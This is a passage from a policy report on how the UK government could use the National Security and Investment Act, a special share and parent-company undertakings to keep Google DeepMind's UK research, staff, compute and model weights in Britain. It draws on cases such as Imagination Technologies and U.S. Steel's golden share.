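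In July 2025 the minister then responsible for the Act announced that he intended to remove the duty to notify "certain internal reorganisations", because they had proven very unlikely to present a risk (McFadden, 2025). A year later, the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026) still described the change as one the government intended to put before Parliament. Mitchell and colleagues thought it unclear whether the exemption would cover all reorganisations or only some. As of September 2026, according to BCLP, the government had published neither details nor a timetable.

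The announced change affects only the duty to notify. An exempt reorganisation would no longer be void for lack of approval, but the government could presumably still call it in within the usual time limits if it found out about it.

A broad exemption for internal reorganisations could let Alphabet spin off the lab without anyone having to notify the government. Alphabet might first put a new company above DeepMind Holdings, an internal reorganisation that currently needs approval. The later distribution of the new company's shares might need no approval if no shareholder received more than 25% of the votes. The government could prevent this by excluding from the exemption any reorganisation that prepares a company for sale or separation.

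### Two deals that met a veto abroad

Other European countries have used screening laws against foreign deals because of a local subsidiary. In February 2023 Flowserve, an American maker of pumps and valves, agreed to buy Velan, a Canadian valve manufacturer, for about $245 million including debt. Two of Velan's French subsidiaries, Segault and Velan SAS, made valves for the nuclear industry, and Segault supplied France's nuclear submarines. In October 2023 the French government refused permission. The companies abandoned the whole deal, including Velan's much larger operations outside France, which raised no French security concern.

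In 2025, Velan sold the two French subsidiaries to Framatome, a French nuclear company, for about $200 million. The price suggests that Flowserve could not easily have left them out and bought the rest of Velan on the same terms. The comparison is imperfect because American asbestos claims had lowered the value of Velan as a whole.

Italy vetoed part of a foreign parent's sale but later allowed it. In July 2023 Safran, the French aerospace group, agreed to buy a flight-control business from the US group RTX for $1.8 billion. The business included Microtecnica, an Italian company that made parts for military aircraft. Italy vetoed the purchase of Microtecnica in November 2023, amid concerns about supplies for the Eurofighter. It approved the purchase with conditions in June 2024, and Safran completed the whole deal in July 2025. Competition reviews also contributed to the delay.

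France and Italy had power over deals between foreign companies because the buyers wanted the local business and the contracts required approval before completion. France's refusal ended the Velan deal. Italy used its veto to get better terms from a buyer it eventually accepted.

### Whether the same leverage would work on Alphabet

A buyer paying about $4.4 trillion for Alphabet would not abandon the deal to keep the UK company. If Britain objected only to the sale of that company, Alphabet could leave it out of the deal, or close it and move its research elsewhere. Flowserve could not have done this as easily with Velan's French factories.

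Britain would have more leverage if it objected to the takeover as a whole. Google has millions of users, data centres and a large advertising business in Britain, and a buyer could not keep all of this while openly defying a British order. Leaving Britain would cost the buyer far more than losing the UK company. But forcing the buyer out would also hurt British consumers and businesses, which would make the threat less believable.

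The maximum fine is large but might not deter a buyer. Five per cent of a $400 billion annual turnover, roughly Alphabet's in 2025, would be $20 billion, which is less than 0.5% of the purchase price. A buyer would probably worry more about prison sentences for executives who travel to Britain and long litigation in one of Google's main markets.

The US government would have reviewed a takeover of this size itself, and might treat a British attempt to block an American merger as a trade dispute. Britain could more easily defend limited conditions, such as security standards in London and notice of transfers, than an attempt to stop the merger. Italy's experience supports this approach, although Safran was a much smaller buyer and had good reason to stay on friendly terms with a European defence customer.

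### The Act compared with a special share

The Act covers more of Alphabet than a special share could. It applies to a takeover at the top of the group and to assets that the UK company has never owned, and the government can use it without Alphabet's agreement. But it applies only when someone gains control of a company or asset. It gives the government no say if the lab stops safety research, appoints a new chief executive or moves its best projects to California using assets that the recipient already controls. The articles that create a special share could cover any of these decisions when the UK company's own board makes them, and could also apply when a founder loses control and nobody else gains it.

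An order under the Act must address a risk to national security and be necessary and proportionate to it, so a minister could not make one over concerns about jobs, scientific openness or the ethics of a product alone. The articles of a special share can protect any interests the government and the company agree on. If the articles let the minister force a sale of the UK company, the buyer would still need approval under the Act.

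The Act has better timing for takeovers, while a special share potentially has better timing for transfers inside the group. A buyer of Alphabet must wait for British approval, whereas most of the special share's remedies begin after the purchase. For asset transfers, the Act does not require notice, and the government can intervene only within five years. The UK company's articles could require it to ask for consent before every important transfer, with no time limit on that right.

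Breaching the Act can lead to fines or prison, which are much harsher than a special shareholder's remedies. The shareholder can ask a court for an order or use the remedies in the articles, such as taking over the parent's votes. These remedies fall on DeepMind Holdings and the UK company, while penalties under the Act can fall on the buyer.

A government could use the articles and the Act together. The articles could require the UK company to tell the minister whenever it gives another Alphabet company new rights over its code or weights, which would give officials the information they need to call in the transfer under the Act. This would work only for assets that the UK company owns or controls, so Google LLC could still transfer its own weights without telling the minister.

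## How staff, compute and weights can move without a share transfer

Alphabet could move most of the lab's work out of the UK company without selling or issuing a single share. It might do so gradually and for ordinary reasons, such as putting researchers closer to the teams that build Google's products. To have any say, the minister would need articles that cover the movement. The usual tool is a disposal clause along these lines:

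```
The company must not sell, transfer or otherwise dispose of assets
worth 25% or more of its total assets without the special
shareholder's written consent.
```

This table applies that clause to nine ways of moving the lab's work:

| Route | Who acts | Legal act needed | Record it leaves | Does the clause apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff get a new project | A research manager | None | Project plans | No |
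| Staff go on secondment | Their employer and the host company | A secondment agreement | Recharges to a different company | No |
| Staff relocate abroad | Their employer, or a new one | A new or amended contract, often a visa | Payroll and immigration files | No |
| New hires go elsewhere | Another Alphabet company | Ordinary job contracts | Job adverts, headcount | No |
| The lab gets less compute | Whoever runs the data centres | None | Scheduling logs | No |
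| Someone copies the weights | Anyone with permission | None, or a licence | Access logs | Probably not |
| Someone else gets the access keys | A system administrator | None | A log of permissions | No |
| Another team trains the next model | The group's research leaders | None | Launch documents | No |
| The research contract shrinks or ends | The customer | Notice, or a smaller order | The contract file, then lower turnover | Usually not |

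### Staff

Reassigning staff is the easiest route. A manager can ask a London team to stop work on its own model and help with one led by colleagues in California. The researchers keep the same employer, desks and pay. Their employer may or may not start billing a different Alphabet company for their time.

The UK company borrows its workforce through secondments, in which an employer lends someone to another organisation but remains the employer. Those employers can lend the same people to someone else. If the UK company employed its own researchers, it would have to agree before they went to a sister company.

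British employment law gives little help. When a business passes to a new employer, the rules known as TUPE usually transfer its staff too, and both employers have to inform the workers' representatives. But TUPE applies only when the employer changes. If a team's work moves to another Alphabet company but Google UK remains the team's employer, there may be nothing to consult about.

Large redundancies would be more visible, because an employer planning to make 20 or more people redundant at one establishment within 90 days must notify the government. Alphabet could avoid redundancies by recruiting in California and not replacing staff who leave London.

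Public documents contain little evidence of such moves. DeepMind's 2024 accounts, for example, report that emissions from commuting and business travel rose from 5,400 to 7,300 tonnes, mainly because of more business travel. The extra trips may have been London researchers visiting colleagues in Mountain View, but they could equally have been trips to conferences.

### Compute

Large AI developers usually share a pool of specialised chips, called accelerators, among many teams. Each team gets a quota and a priority that determines whose work runs first when the machines are full. Whoever manages the pool can halve a team's quota by changing a setting. Lowering the team's priority can do almost as much damage, because its experiments then wait in a queue or stop whenever a higher-priority job arrives.

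The UK company doesn't dispose of anything when this happens, because it never owned the machines. The only disposal of tangible assets in its 2024 accounts was £7,000 of construction in progress.

The special share would give more protection if a contract promised the UK company a certain amount of compute. Google could then lawfully cut the allocation only if the UK company's directors agreed to change the contract, and the articles could require the minister's consent to that change. It is not known whether such a contract exists.

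### Weights

A lawyer for Alphabet could reasonably argue that a disposal clause does not cover copying weights, because the company that copies them still has the originals. The drafter can deal with this by also requiring consent for copies and licences, although that would help only with weights the UK company owns.

Custody of the weights can also change without anyone copying them. Companies often encrypt valuable files, so whoever controls the decryption keys controls the weights in practice. Suppose a security team in London has to approve every request to export a model, and the group then gives that job to a team in California. The files stay on the same disks, but the London team can no longer refuse a request, and researchers in London may need the California team's permission to use the model.

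The third route makes the old weights less important, because a frontier model loses much of its value once a better one replaces it. If another Alphabet company trains the successor, the UK company could keep full custody of the old model and still have little worth protecting after a year or two. Parts of the old model's data, code and methods would probably go into the new one, so a clause covering only finished weights would miss most of what had moved.

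### The research contract

An Alphabet company that buys research from the UK company could end its service agreement or order less next year. The UK company would then lose income without transferring any assets.

A disposal clause might apply if the UK company gave up a right it could have enforced. For instance, if the agreement required a year's notice and the directors let the customer leave at once, they would give up a year's fees. The articles could expressly extend the clause to waivers and changes to important contracts. But if the customer served out the notice period, the UK company would have made no decision for the minister to veto.

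The published accounts are late and can mislead. A contract that shrank in January 2024 would not have shown up in them until July 2025 at the earliest. Staff and related costs rose by 22% in 2024 although turnover fell by 13%, so the fall in turnover may not reflect a loss of work. The accounting policy bases revenue on financial results "as agreed between parties", so the fee can change for reasons unrelated to how much research people do in London.

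Tax records are likely to be more informative. Transfer pricing rules require companies in the same group to charge each other roughly what unrelated companies would, and a group that moves a valuable activity abroad may have to justify the price. The UK company has a transfer pricing policy, which its auditor reviewed. It also has to work out its qualifying research costs for the British tax credit it claims. But the tax authority has a duty of confidentiality, so the minister can't count on seeing these papers without a right to get them from the company.

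### What a 25% threshold would cover

On the UK company's total assets at the end of 2024, the sample clause would require the minister's consent for a disposal of at least:

```
0.25 x £687.4 million = £171.8 million
```

If the drafter measured assets by their book value, as such clauses often do, the results would be odd:

| Transaction | Value for the clause | Consent needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Give away all the fixed assets, including goodwill | £1.3 million | No |
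| Give away a model with no book value | £0 | No |
| Pay a dividend as large as the one in 2023 | £175 million | Yes, if the clause covers dividends |

The minister could therefore be able to veto a routine dividend but not the gift of a frontier model. A broad clause might also cover payments into the cash pool, since the UK company could move more than £171.8 million into it in the ordinary course of business.

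Copying the three tests in the Rolls-Royce Holdings articles would not help. The first compares the net assets being sold with the company's total net assets. For the UK company, the threshold would be £139 million, and a model with no book value would again count as zero. The second uses the sale price, which Alphabet could set at £1 for a sale between its own subsidiaries. The third uses average profits. The UK company's profits come from research fees, so a model would also count as zero under this test unless an accountant attributed some of those fees to it.

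The drafter could value the weights at their market price or at the cost of training the model again. A model that would cost £500 million to retrain would be well over the threshold. But few companies sell frontier weights outright, so two honest valuers could arrive at very different market prices, and the cost of retraining last year's model may fall quickly as chips and methods improve.

A simpler clause would list the key assets, such as the weights of models above a certain size, their training code and the keys that protect them, and require consent to transfer any of them, whatever its value. Such a clause would have required consent for the 2019 distribution of intellectual property, which had a nil book value, if that property had been listed.

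### Functional triggers

Even a complete list of assets would not cover the reassignment of researchers or a cut in the lab's share of computing power. A functional trigger would cover both, because it applies when the lab's role shrinks by a specified amount, whichever company caused the change.

The UK company's articles can't forbid Google LLC to reallocate its own machines, but they can provide that DeepMind Holdings loses its votes in the UK company if the lab's share of the computing falls too far. They could attach consequences to a takeover of Alphabet in the same way.

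Four measures cover most of the routes:

| Measure | Baseline | How to measure it | How to evade it | Ordinary business it could obstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research staff | The lab's average share of the group's AI researchers over the past year | Payroll locations and time charged to projects | Keep the numbers up but move the senior people | Hiring abroad; resignations |
| Accelerator-hours | The lab's average share of research computing over four quarters | Scheduling logs, adjusted for chip speed | Run another team's work under the lab's name | One very large training run; a surge in customer demand |
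| Location and custody of weights | A register of full copies and of who can copy, alter or delete them | Access logs and digital fingerprints of the files | Train a new model to imitate the old one | Serving a model from a new data centre |
| Lead role in new models | The models that UK-based staff led in the past two years | Who approved the design, the training run and the release | Appoint a London leader who follows orders from elsewhere | Choosing the best person for a project |

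In all of these, the lab's staff should mean the people who work mainly in Britain on the UK company's research, whichever Alphabet company pays them.

**Staff.** The proportion of a group's AI researchers who work for the lab can fall even if nobody leaves. Suppose 1,500 of the group's 5,000 AI researchers work for the lab, or 30%. If the group hires another 2,500 elsewhere, the proportion drops to 20%. A government that mainly wants to keep expertise in Britain should therefore count the lab's researchers. If it wants influence over the group's most advanced work, the proportion is more useful.

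Neither a minister nor Alphabet can stop a researcher from resigning to join a competitor. If staff numbers fall, the company should therefore first have to give notice and explain why. The articles could allow stronger remedies if the company then failed to fill the posts in Britain.

**Compute.** Accelerator-hours are a poor measure of the lab's compute because chips improve. Suppose the lab used 100 million hours last year and gets 60 million this year, on chips three times as fast. Its computing power has risen by 80% even though its hours have fallen by 40%. A drafter should convert the hours into a standard unit, such as the work one reference chip does in an hour, and then compare the lab's total with the rest of the group's.

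Figures for a single quarter would also be misleading, because a large training run can occupy much of a company's capacity for months, and the next run might be the lab's. Averaging over four quarters removes most of this distortion but delays any warning.

**Weights.** A digital fingerprint, a short code computed from a file, can identify an exact copy of a model's weights. It would not identify a slightly retrained model, because changing even a few numbers in the file changes the fingerprint. Distillation, which trains a second model on the outputs of the first, can transfer much of the first model's ability without copying any weights. The clause should therefore include models that another company derives from a listed one.

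The register also has to let Google run a popular model in many data centres, and a veto over each copy would be impractical. The articles could exempt copies used only to answer customers' requests, provided the people operating the servers cannot export or alter the weights.

**Leadership.** The lead role is the hardest of the four to measure and perhaps the most important. A lab may keep its staff and computers but work on parts of a project that someone else designs. Records of who chose the architecture, approved the main training run and decided on the release could serve as evidence. Reasonable people could still disagree about who led a model with hundreds of contributors on two continents.

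The minister could combine the two numerical measures to reduce false alarms:

```
S = the lab's share of AI research staff
C = the lab's share of AI research computing
(both averaged over four quarters)

Notice:    S or C falls at least 10% below its baseline.

Remedies:  S or C falls at least 50% below its baseline, or
           both fall at least 30% below their baselines.
```

The percentages are illustrative. If S fell from 30% to 27% and C from 25% to 12%, staff would be down by 10% and computing by 52%, so the remedies would apply. A rule that required both measures to fall sharply would let the group withdraw computing from a fully staffed lab without triggering them.

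All this depends on data that other Alphabet companies hold, and the UK company may have no right to demand it. If the baseline is set when the government takes its share, and the leadership has already moved to Mountain View by then, the trigger will protect only what is left in London.

### Imagination Technologies and its owners

Imagination Technologies, a Hertfordshire chip designer, is a useful test of these triggers because the dispute was about people and know-how, and its shares did not change hands. It licenses designs for graphics processors, which customers build into products such as phones.

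The private equity firm Canyon Bridge bought Imagination in 2017 for £550 million, according to the BBC's *China's investment spree in UK gave it access to military-grade technology*. Shortly before, the United States had blocked Canyon Bridge from buying Lattice, an American chipmaker. The British government vetted the Imagination purchase and allowed it.

Imagination described the ownership in a correction to evidence that MPs heard in May 2020, published in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *The FCO's role in blocking foreign asset stripping in the UK* (2020):

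```
China Reform                   Chinese state investor
|  35.29%, the largest holding
China Venture Capital Fund
|  100%
Yitai Capital                  Hong Kong company
|  99%                         (Canyon Bridge: 1%, as manager)
The Canyon Bridge fund
|
Imagination Technologies
```

Yitai was a limited partner, an investor that supplies money but leaves decisions to the fund's manager. Ray Bingham, a Canyon Bridge partner who was also Imagination's acting chief executive at the time, told the committee that the limited partners had no say in how Imagination was run.

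Ron Black, Imagination's chief executive until April 2020, gave a very different account in evidence to the Business and Trade Committee's *China and the UK economy* (2026). He said that the Chinese investors would stop Canyon Bridge's management fees when they wanted something different. He estimated the fees at very roughly $20 million a year, based on what such funds usually charge. If Black is right, China Reform had practical control without a majority of any kind, and the usual tests of shares or votes would not have applied.

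### The attempted board changes

Black says that China Reform invited him to a teahouse in Beijing in 2019 and asked him to work for it directly. His job would have been to move the British engineers' knowledge to engineers in China and then lay off the British ones. He refused. The BBC reports that China Reform has not commented on this.

That autumn, according to Bingham, China Reform began to argue that it could help Imagination more if it were closer to the board. It suggested four new directors, three of them from China Reform. In May 2020 the board consisted of three Canyon Bridge partners, so the new directors would have outnumbered them.

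Black sought help from the government before the plan became public. He told the Business and Trade Committee that he had approached his local MP, another MP known for being tough on China, and the intelligence agency GCHQ, but got no help. The BBC reported that officials were sympathetic but regarded the matter as private business.

On 6 April 2020 Black and other senior managers resigned. John Rayfield, the chief technical officer, told MPs that he had left because he thought the new board would make it very hard to sell designs in the United States. ITPro's *GCHQ and NCSC alerted over Imagination Technologies Chinese takeover* reported that the security agencies were following the story. Oliver Dowden, the culture secretary, also took an interest, and China Reform withdrew its nominees. The committee's chair said they were withdrawn about 24 hours before the board was due to meet.

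It is hard to know how much the government contributed. Bingham said its views were one influence among many, along with the views of managers, employees and lawyers. The resignations probably mattered a lot, since Imagination's value was in its engineers. The intervention succeeded, but it came after the company's leaders had risked their jobs to draw attention to the problem.

The episode also shows the value of a precise duty to notify. Bingham told the Foreign Affairs Committee that Imagination had sought legal advice and been told it "probably should" report the appointments, but he knew of no clear rule.

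### The alleged technology transfers

In May 2020 Bingham told MPs that Imagination had moved no operations to China and transferred no technology to secure access to the Chinese market. Hossein Yassaie, an earlier chief executive, also thought there had probably been no transfer by then. But Bingham said the company was building up engineering and customer support in China, under a plan Black had been developing.

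The research group UK-China Transparency accused Imagination's managers and Canyon Bridge of later helping to transfer important technology to Chinese companies that now compete with Imagination, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese GPU designers received key technologies from British company Imagination Technology*. One of the alleged recipients was Moore Threads, which designs graphics processors.

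Computing's *UK chip designer denies accusations of AI technology transfers to China* reported two whistleblowers' account of how a technology transfer might have worked. They said that licences for Moore Threads and another Chinese designer, Biren, included "knowledge transfer programmes" so broad that the customers' specialists could almost certainly reproduce all of the technology. Imagination denies deliberately transferring its key technology. It told the BBC that it had always complied with export and trade laws in its licensing, and that its technology is not used in military products. But the BBC reported as fact that Imagination's technology went to China after Black left.

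Black had explained to MPs in 2020 how a licence can become a transfer. He was speaking about licensing businesses in general and declined to discuss Imagination itself. The steps were:

1. The customer buys a licence to use a design that it cannot easily modify.
2. It asks for help with the source code and pays for that separately.
3. It pays for training, because its engineers don't fully understand the code.
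4. Some of the supplier's key employees go to work for the customer.

Each step can look like normal business, and the supplier still owns its design at the end. But the customer can now improve the design and build its successor without the supplier.

The same steps would be even easier inside Alphabet. A sister company wouldn't need to buy a licence, and its engineers could learn from the lab's engineers by working on the same project. This could happen without anyone intending to empty the lab.

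### What the tribunal found

Imagination's directors orally agreed to let Black withdraw his resignation and told staff that it was business as usual, but then dismissed him on 10 April 2020. An employment tribunal later ruled the dismissal automatically unfair. Law360's *Tech Biz Unfairly Fired CEO For Whistleblowing On China Deal* reports that the case concerned his warnings about the risk of moving the company's headquarters to China in return for investment.

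The Employment Tribunals' *Dr Ron Black v Imagination Technologies Group Limited and Others Reasons* (2026) gives Black's whistleblowing as the primary reason for his dismissal. The secondary reasons included his part in coordinating the managers' resignations and the bad publicity that followed. The tribunal reduced his compensation by 20% for his conduct. It also found that Bingham was willing to keep him but joined the other directors, partly to preserve unity and partly because of pressure from China Reform.

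That finding is hard to reconcile with Bingham's argument to MPs, less than four weeks after the dismissal, that the withdrawal of the nominees proved Canyon Bridge's independence from China Reform. An investor can evidently influence who runs a company even if it fails to get its nominees onto the board.

The tribunal awarded Black $1,997,257, according to the Employment Tribunals' *Dr Ron Black v Imagination Technologies Group Limited others 3307544.2020 Remedy Judgment* (2026). Black told MPs that he had put his total loss at $257 million. The tribunal limited his lost earnings to six months because it thought he would have left by then anyway. An award of that size would not deter a wealthy owner from removing an executive who objected to a transfer.

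The reasons for the award do not establish whether technology went to China. UK-China Transparency asked for documents from the case, but the tribunal refused and in May 2026 declined to reconsider. The Employment Tribunals' *Dr Ron Black v Imagination Technologies Group Limited Others 3307544.2020 Reconsideration Judgment* (2026) explains that UK-China Transparency wanted the documents for its research on the Chinese government and had not shown how releasing them would serve open justice.

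### How the triggers would have performed

The British government had no known special share in Imagination. If it had held one, a trigger based on share transfers would not have applied in 2020, because the Canyon Bridge fund owned the company throughout. A trigger based on control of the board might also have failed. China Reform had no legal power to appoint directors and only suggested names to Canyon Bridge. Its three candidates would have equalled the existing directors in number, so they would not have formed a majority. A requirement for the minister's consent to every new director would have worked better.

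The staff measure would have shown the loss too late for the minister to prevent it. Imagination had 581 employees in the UK in May 2020, and under the plan that Black describes, the company would have laid off its engineers only after they had passed on what they knew.

A custody measure triggered by every licence would have stopped Imagination's business, which depends on giving customers access to its designs. To be useful, the measure would have had to distinguish permission to use a design from access to source code, permission to modify the design, and extensive training for the customer's staff. An equivalent measure for an AI lab would let sister companies run a model freely but require notice before they received a full copy of the weights, the right to retrain the model, or months of help from the people who built it.

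Black doubted that rules could do this, because people can design around them. He thought a company needs managers who understand what a series of deals is for and are willing to stop it. A special share could support such managers by requiring notice before the company removes its chief executive or head of research. That protection would be weak at Google DeepMind, where the person who runs the lab isn't a director of the UK company.

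The government had promises from Canyon Bridge instead of a special share in Imagination. In 2017 Canyon Bridge committed to keep Imagination's headquarters and workforce in the UK, and to keep the UK as the driving force behind its technology. In 2020 an MP asked Bingham whether he would turn the commitment to a substantial British presence into a legal undertaking, and he replied that it was something "we could consider".

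## Binding the parent and restricting dealings inside the group

A government that wants a stronger promise than Canyon Bridge gave needs one it can enforce against the parent. It may also need a ring-fence, which is a set of rules that keeps a subsidiary's assets, people and decisions separate from the rest of its group. Governments already use such arrangements for an American steelmaker, British electricity and water companies, and foreign-owned defence contractors in the United States.

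### U.S. Steel's share and its security agreement

In December 2023 the Japanese company Nippon Steel agreed to buy U.S. Steel in a deal worth $14.9 billion. President Biden prohibited the purchase in January 2025 on national security grounds. President Trump ordered a new review and allowed the purchase that June. *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025) summarises the terms. U.S. Steel became a wholly owned subsidiary of Nippon Steel and issued one special share, a Class G preferred share, to the US government. The share pays no dividend, but its holder can appoint one director and veto specified decisions.

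The government also has a contract, the National Security Agreement, which binds the parent as well as the subsidiary. Trump's order, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation*, keeps the purchase prohibited unless Nippon Steel, its American subsidiary and U.S. Steel sign the agreement and keep complying with it. A serious breach by Nippon Steel could therefore put its ownership of U.S. Steel at risk.

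Under the agreement, Nippon Steel must invest about $11 billion in U.S. Steel by 2028. U.S. Steel's chief executive, other key managers and most of its directors must be US citizens. Three independent directors form a Government Security Committee, which supervises compliance and reports to the board and the government. Nippon Steel also promises not to interfere when U.S. Steel seeks protection from imports under American trade law. The investment and this promise depend on what the parent does, so articles binding only the subsidiary could not have secured them.

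Much of this is ordinary practice for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases. Lawyers told S&P Global (2025) that CFIUS agreements often require a government-approved director or require operations to stay in the country. The share and the required investment were unusual.

*White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a Harvard Law Review article, says that a share can adapt to changing circumstances better than a contract full of fixed prohibitions, because the company can ask for consent and argue its case. That would suit an AI lab, where a list of forbidden transfers might be out of date within a year. However, the protection then depends on the judgement of whoever decides whether to consent.

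### What U.S. Steel needs consent for

Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces the consent list from the charter that U.S. Steel filed in June 2025. (A charter does roughly the job of a British company's articles.) The company needs written consent to do any of the following:

| Subject | Decision that needs consent | Last date, if any |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | Change or waive its provisions, except as the security agreement allows | None |
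| Name and location | Change the name, move the headquarters from Pittsburgh, or move the company's legal home abroad | None |
| Investment | Reduce, waive or delay the promised spending | None |
| Granite City Works | Close, idle or sell the plant | June 2027 |
| Other production sites | Close, idle or sell them | June 2035 |
| Trade cases | Depart from the recommendations of the Treasury and Commerce departments | None |
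| Acquisitions | Make a material purchase of a US business that competes with U.S. Steel or its suppliers | None |
| Prices | Let average spot prices over six months fall below 85% of a market index | None |
| Japanese aid | Accept direct financial help from Japan's government, with exceptions for commercial finance and research in Japan | None |
| Pay | Cut employees' base salaries | June 2030 |
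| Sourcing | Materially change its sourcing of raw materials and steel in the US, unless the change is meant to benefit the company or its customers | None |

The two rules on production sites make exceptions for temporary idling and for events outside the company's control. They apply to named or defined sites regardless of their value, as the list of key AI assets suggested in the previous section would for those assets.

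Any action the company takes without the necessary consent is void under the charter. U.S. Steel also cannot avoid the listed restrictions by merging with another company, because the opening words cover indirect changes made through a merger.

*Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* (Cooley, Carone and Liu, 2025) quotes the companies' own summary, which adds transfers of production or jobs outside the United States. Of all the items, this is the closest to moving an AI lab's work to a sister company abroad, but the June charter does not list it separately. The rules on plants and sourcing would cover some transfers, and the unpublished agreement may cover the rest.

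A later charter may also have different wording. The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* identifies the June document as the fifth restated charter, and by November the president was citing a sixth.

Even a clear ban on moving jobs abroad would let the parent move them to another of its companies in the same country. The United Steelworkers union feared that Nippon Steel would move work to non-union plants, and the share does not prevent this, according to Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), republished from Bloomberg Law. Similarly, a clause protecting an AI lab's jobs "in Britain" would let Alphabet move the work from the UK company to another of its British companies, where the minister has no share.

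### How the US government has used its powers

In September 2025 U.S. Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at Granite City Works, an Illinois plant with about 800 employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that Trump would use the special share to prevent this, according to the Associated Press's *White House says it blocked U.S. Steel’s decision to stop processing steel* (2025). The company reversed its decision within the month. In a statement reported by TTNews, the White House attributed the reversal to "the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority".

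The company might have argued that stopping the slabs was only a temporary idling, which the charter allows, but the threat worked without anyone having to settle that question. The Ministry of Defence did not succeed with Halliburton in 2006. Lutnick's case was different because he was objecting to a decision by the subsidiary itself, which could be blocked by refusing consent.

U.S. Steel began restarting a blast furnace at Granite City that December. The company attributed the restart to customer demand (*U. S. Steel to Restart Granite City’s Blast Furnace B*, 2025), so the restart is not good evidence that the veto changed its long-term plans. The rule protecting the plant expires in June 2027.

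The government took longer to fill its board seat. Trump (2025), in *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, on 20 November, five months after the purchase closed. The same letter made William Kimmitt, an under secretary at the department, responsible for giving or refusing consent.

The charter gives the consent rights to Donald Trump by name while he is president, and to the Treasury and Commerce departments at any other time. The White House told the Associated Press that the share belonged to whoever was president, but the wording quoted in the AP's report, *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* (2025), does not support this. British special shares belong to an office, such as Defence Secretary, so the articles don't need rewriting after an election.

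The share may also have affected bargaining between U.S. Steel and its workers in 2026. Labour experts quoted by Portside thought the veto gave the union some job protection before talks began. They also thought it might make the company more cautious about pay, because the company would find it harder to change its investment plans later. In November the two sides reached a tentative contract that includes $4.5 billion of investment at unionised sites, according to WPXI's *United Steelworkers reach tentative agreement with US Steel on new contract* (2026). It is not known how much the special share contributed to those terms.

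### If someone bought Nippon Steel

The June 2025 consent list does not cover a change of control of Nippon Steel. The list restricts what U.S. Steel does, and a buyer could acquire Nippon Steel without any action by U.S. Steel. The list also does not cover a sale by Nippon Steel of its ordinary shares in U.S. Steel.

Trump's order mentions the purchasers' shareholders and ultimate owners, but only to stop them from buying U.S. Steel by another route without a security agreement. It doesn't require a later buyer of Nippon Steel to sign anything. But the president reserved the power to issue further orders about Nippon Steel or U.S. Steel. A foreign buyer of Nippon Steel would probably also face a new CFIUS review because it would gain control of an American business, while an American buyer would not, since CFIUS reviews foreign control.

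The security agreement may contain a clause on this, but the parties have not published the agreement. Without such a clause, Nippon Steel would still have to keep its promises if it were taken over, because a company remains bound by its contracts when its shareholders change. But the buyer would have made no promises itself, and it could put a new holding company between Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel or sell U.S. Steel to a company that had never signed the agreement.

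### Promises from the ultimate controller

British electricity and water licences deal with new owners more directly. A company that runs an electricity network needs a licence from the energy regulator, Ofgem. The licence's standard conditions require the company to obtain an ultimate-controller undertaking, which is an enforceable promise from whoever controls the group not to make the company break its legal obligations.

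In these licences, "ultimate controller" covers any holding company at the top of the group and anyone who, through ownership or a contract, can control or significantly influence the policy of the licensed company or its holding companies. A group can therefore have several ultimate controllers, and all of them must sign.

The standard electricity transmission condition works like this:

1. A person or company becomes an ultimate controller.
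2. The licensed company has seven days to obtain a signed undertaking and must send the regulator a copy.
3. The controller promises to avoid any action likely to make the company breach its licence or the Electricity Act, and to keep its other subsidiaries from doing so.
4. If the company's directors learn that the controller has broken the promise, or that it is no longer enforceable, they must tell the regulator immediately.
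5. The regulator can order the company to enforce it.

If the undertaking is missing, or the controller has broken it and not remedied the breach, the company needs the regulator's consent for any new agreement with the controller or its other subsidiaries. The company also risks a fine of up to 10% of its turnover for breaching its own licence.

Water licences have a similar condition. The controller of a water company also promises to supply the information the company needs to meet its obligations. An AI lab would need the same promise, because other Alphabet companies hold the computing and payroll data that the functional triggers in the previous section depend on.

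Under the electricity definition, Alphabet would sign as the company at the top. Its founders, Page and Brin, would probably have to sign as well, although neither has a majority of the votes. If they sold their shares gradually and nobody replaced them, Alphabet's own promise would still apply.

The condition requires the new controller to sign within seven days, when it is already in charge, and gives the regulator no veto over the change of control. The old controller's promise lasts only while it remains an ultimate controller, so there may be a few days when nobody is bound. A contract for an AI lab could avoid this gap by keeping the old parent bound until the new one signs.

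Enforcing the promise is also a problem, because the controller makes it to the licensed company and the regulator acts by ordering that company to enforce it. Directors chosen by a parent will rarely want to sue it. The UK company's two directors both come from Alphabet's side, so a minister would do better to be a party to the undertaking, with the power to enforce it directly.

### How the undertakings have worked

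Wessex Water survived the collapse of its ultimate parent, the American energy group Enron. Azurix, a company created by Enron, bought Wessex in 1998. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, but Wessex kept supplying water, and the Malaysian group YTL bought it the following year. A promise from a bankrupt parent is worth little, so the rules that kept Wessex's money and assets apart from Enron's probably mattered more than any undertaking from the parent.

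An undertaking to avoid causing a breach does not oblige shareholders to provide money. Thames Water's shareholders agreed in 2023 to provide £750 million on certain conditions. In March 2024 they refused to pay the first £500 million, saying that the regulator's demands had made the company's plan uninvestable. They could let the company run short of money without breaking such an undertaking.

The water regulator, Ofwat, fined Thames Water £122.7 million in May 2025, including £18.2 million over dividends that broke licence rules. The water company was liable for the fine, although the dividends had gone to companies above it in the group.

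Both difficulties would be worse for an AI lab. If Alphabet promised not to harm the UK company, it might still be able to give the lab fewer chips, just as Thames's shareholders could withhold cash. Alphabet would have to commit to a supply of chips in the contract. A fine on the UK company would be pointless because its money comes from Alphabet, so the parent should make any payment for a breach.

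### Foreign-owned defence contractors in the United States

A company needs a security clearance from the US government before it can work on classified contracts. If a foreign company owns it, the government first requires measures to limit the owner's influence. The defence department's security agency usually chooses between two kinds of agreement when the foreign owner has full control:

| | Special security agreement | Proxy agreement |
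|---|---|---|
| Who votes the owner's shares? | The foreign owner | US citizens approved by the government, called proxy holders |
| Can the owner have a representative on the board? | Yes | No |
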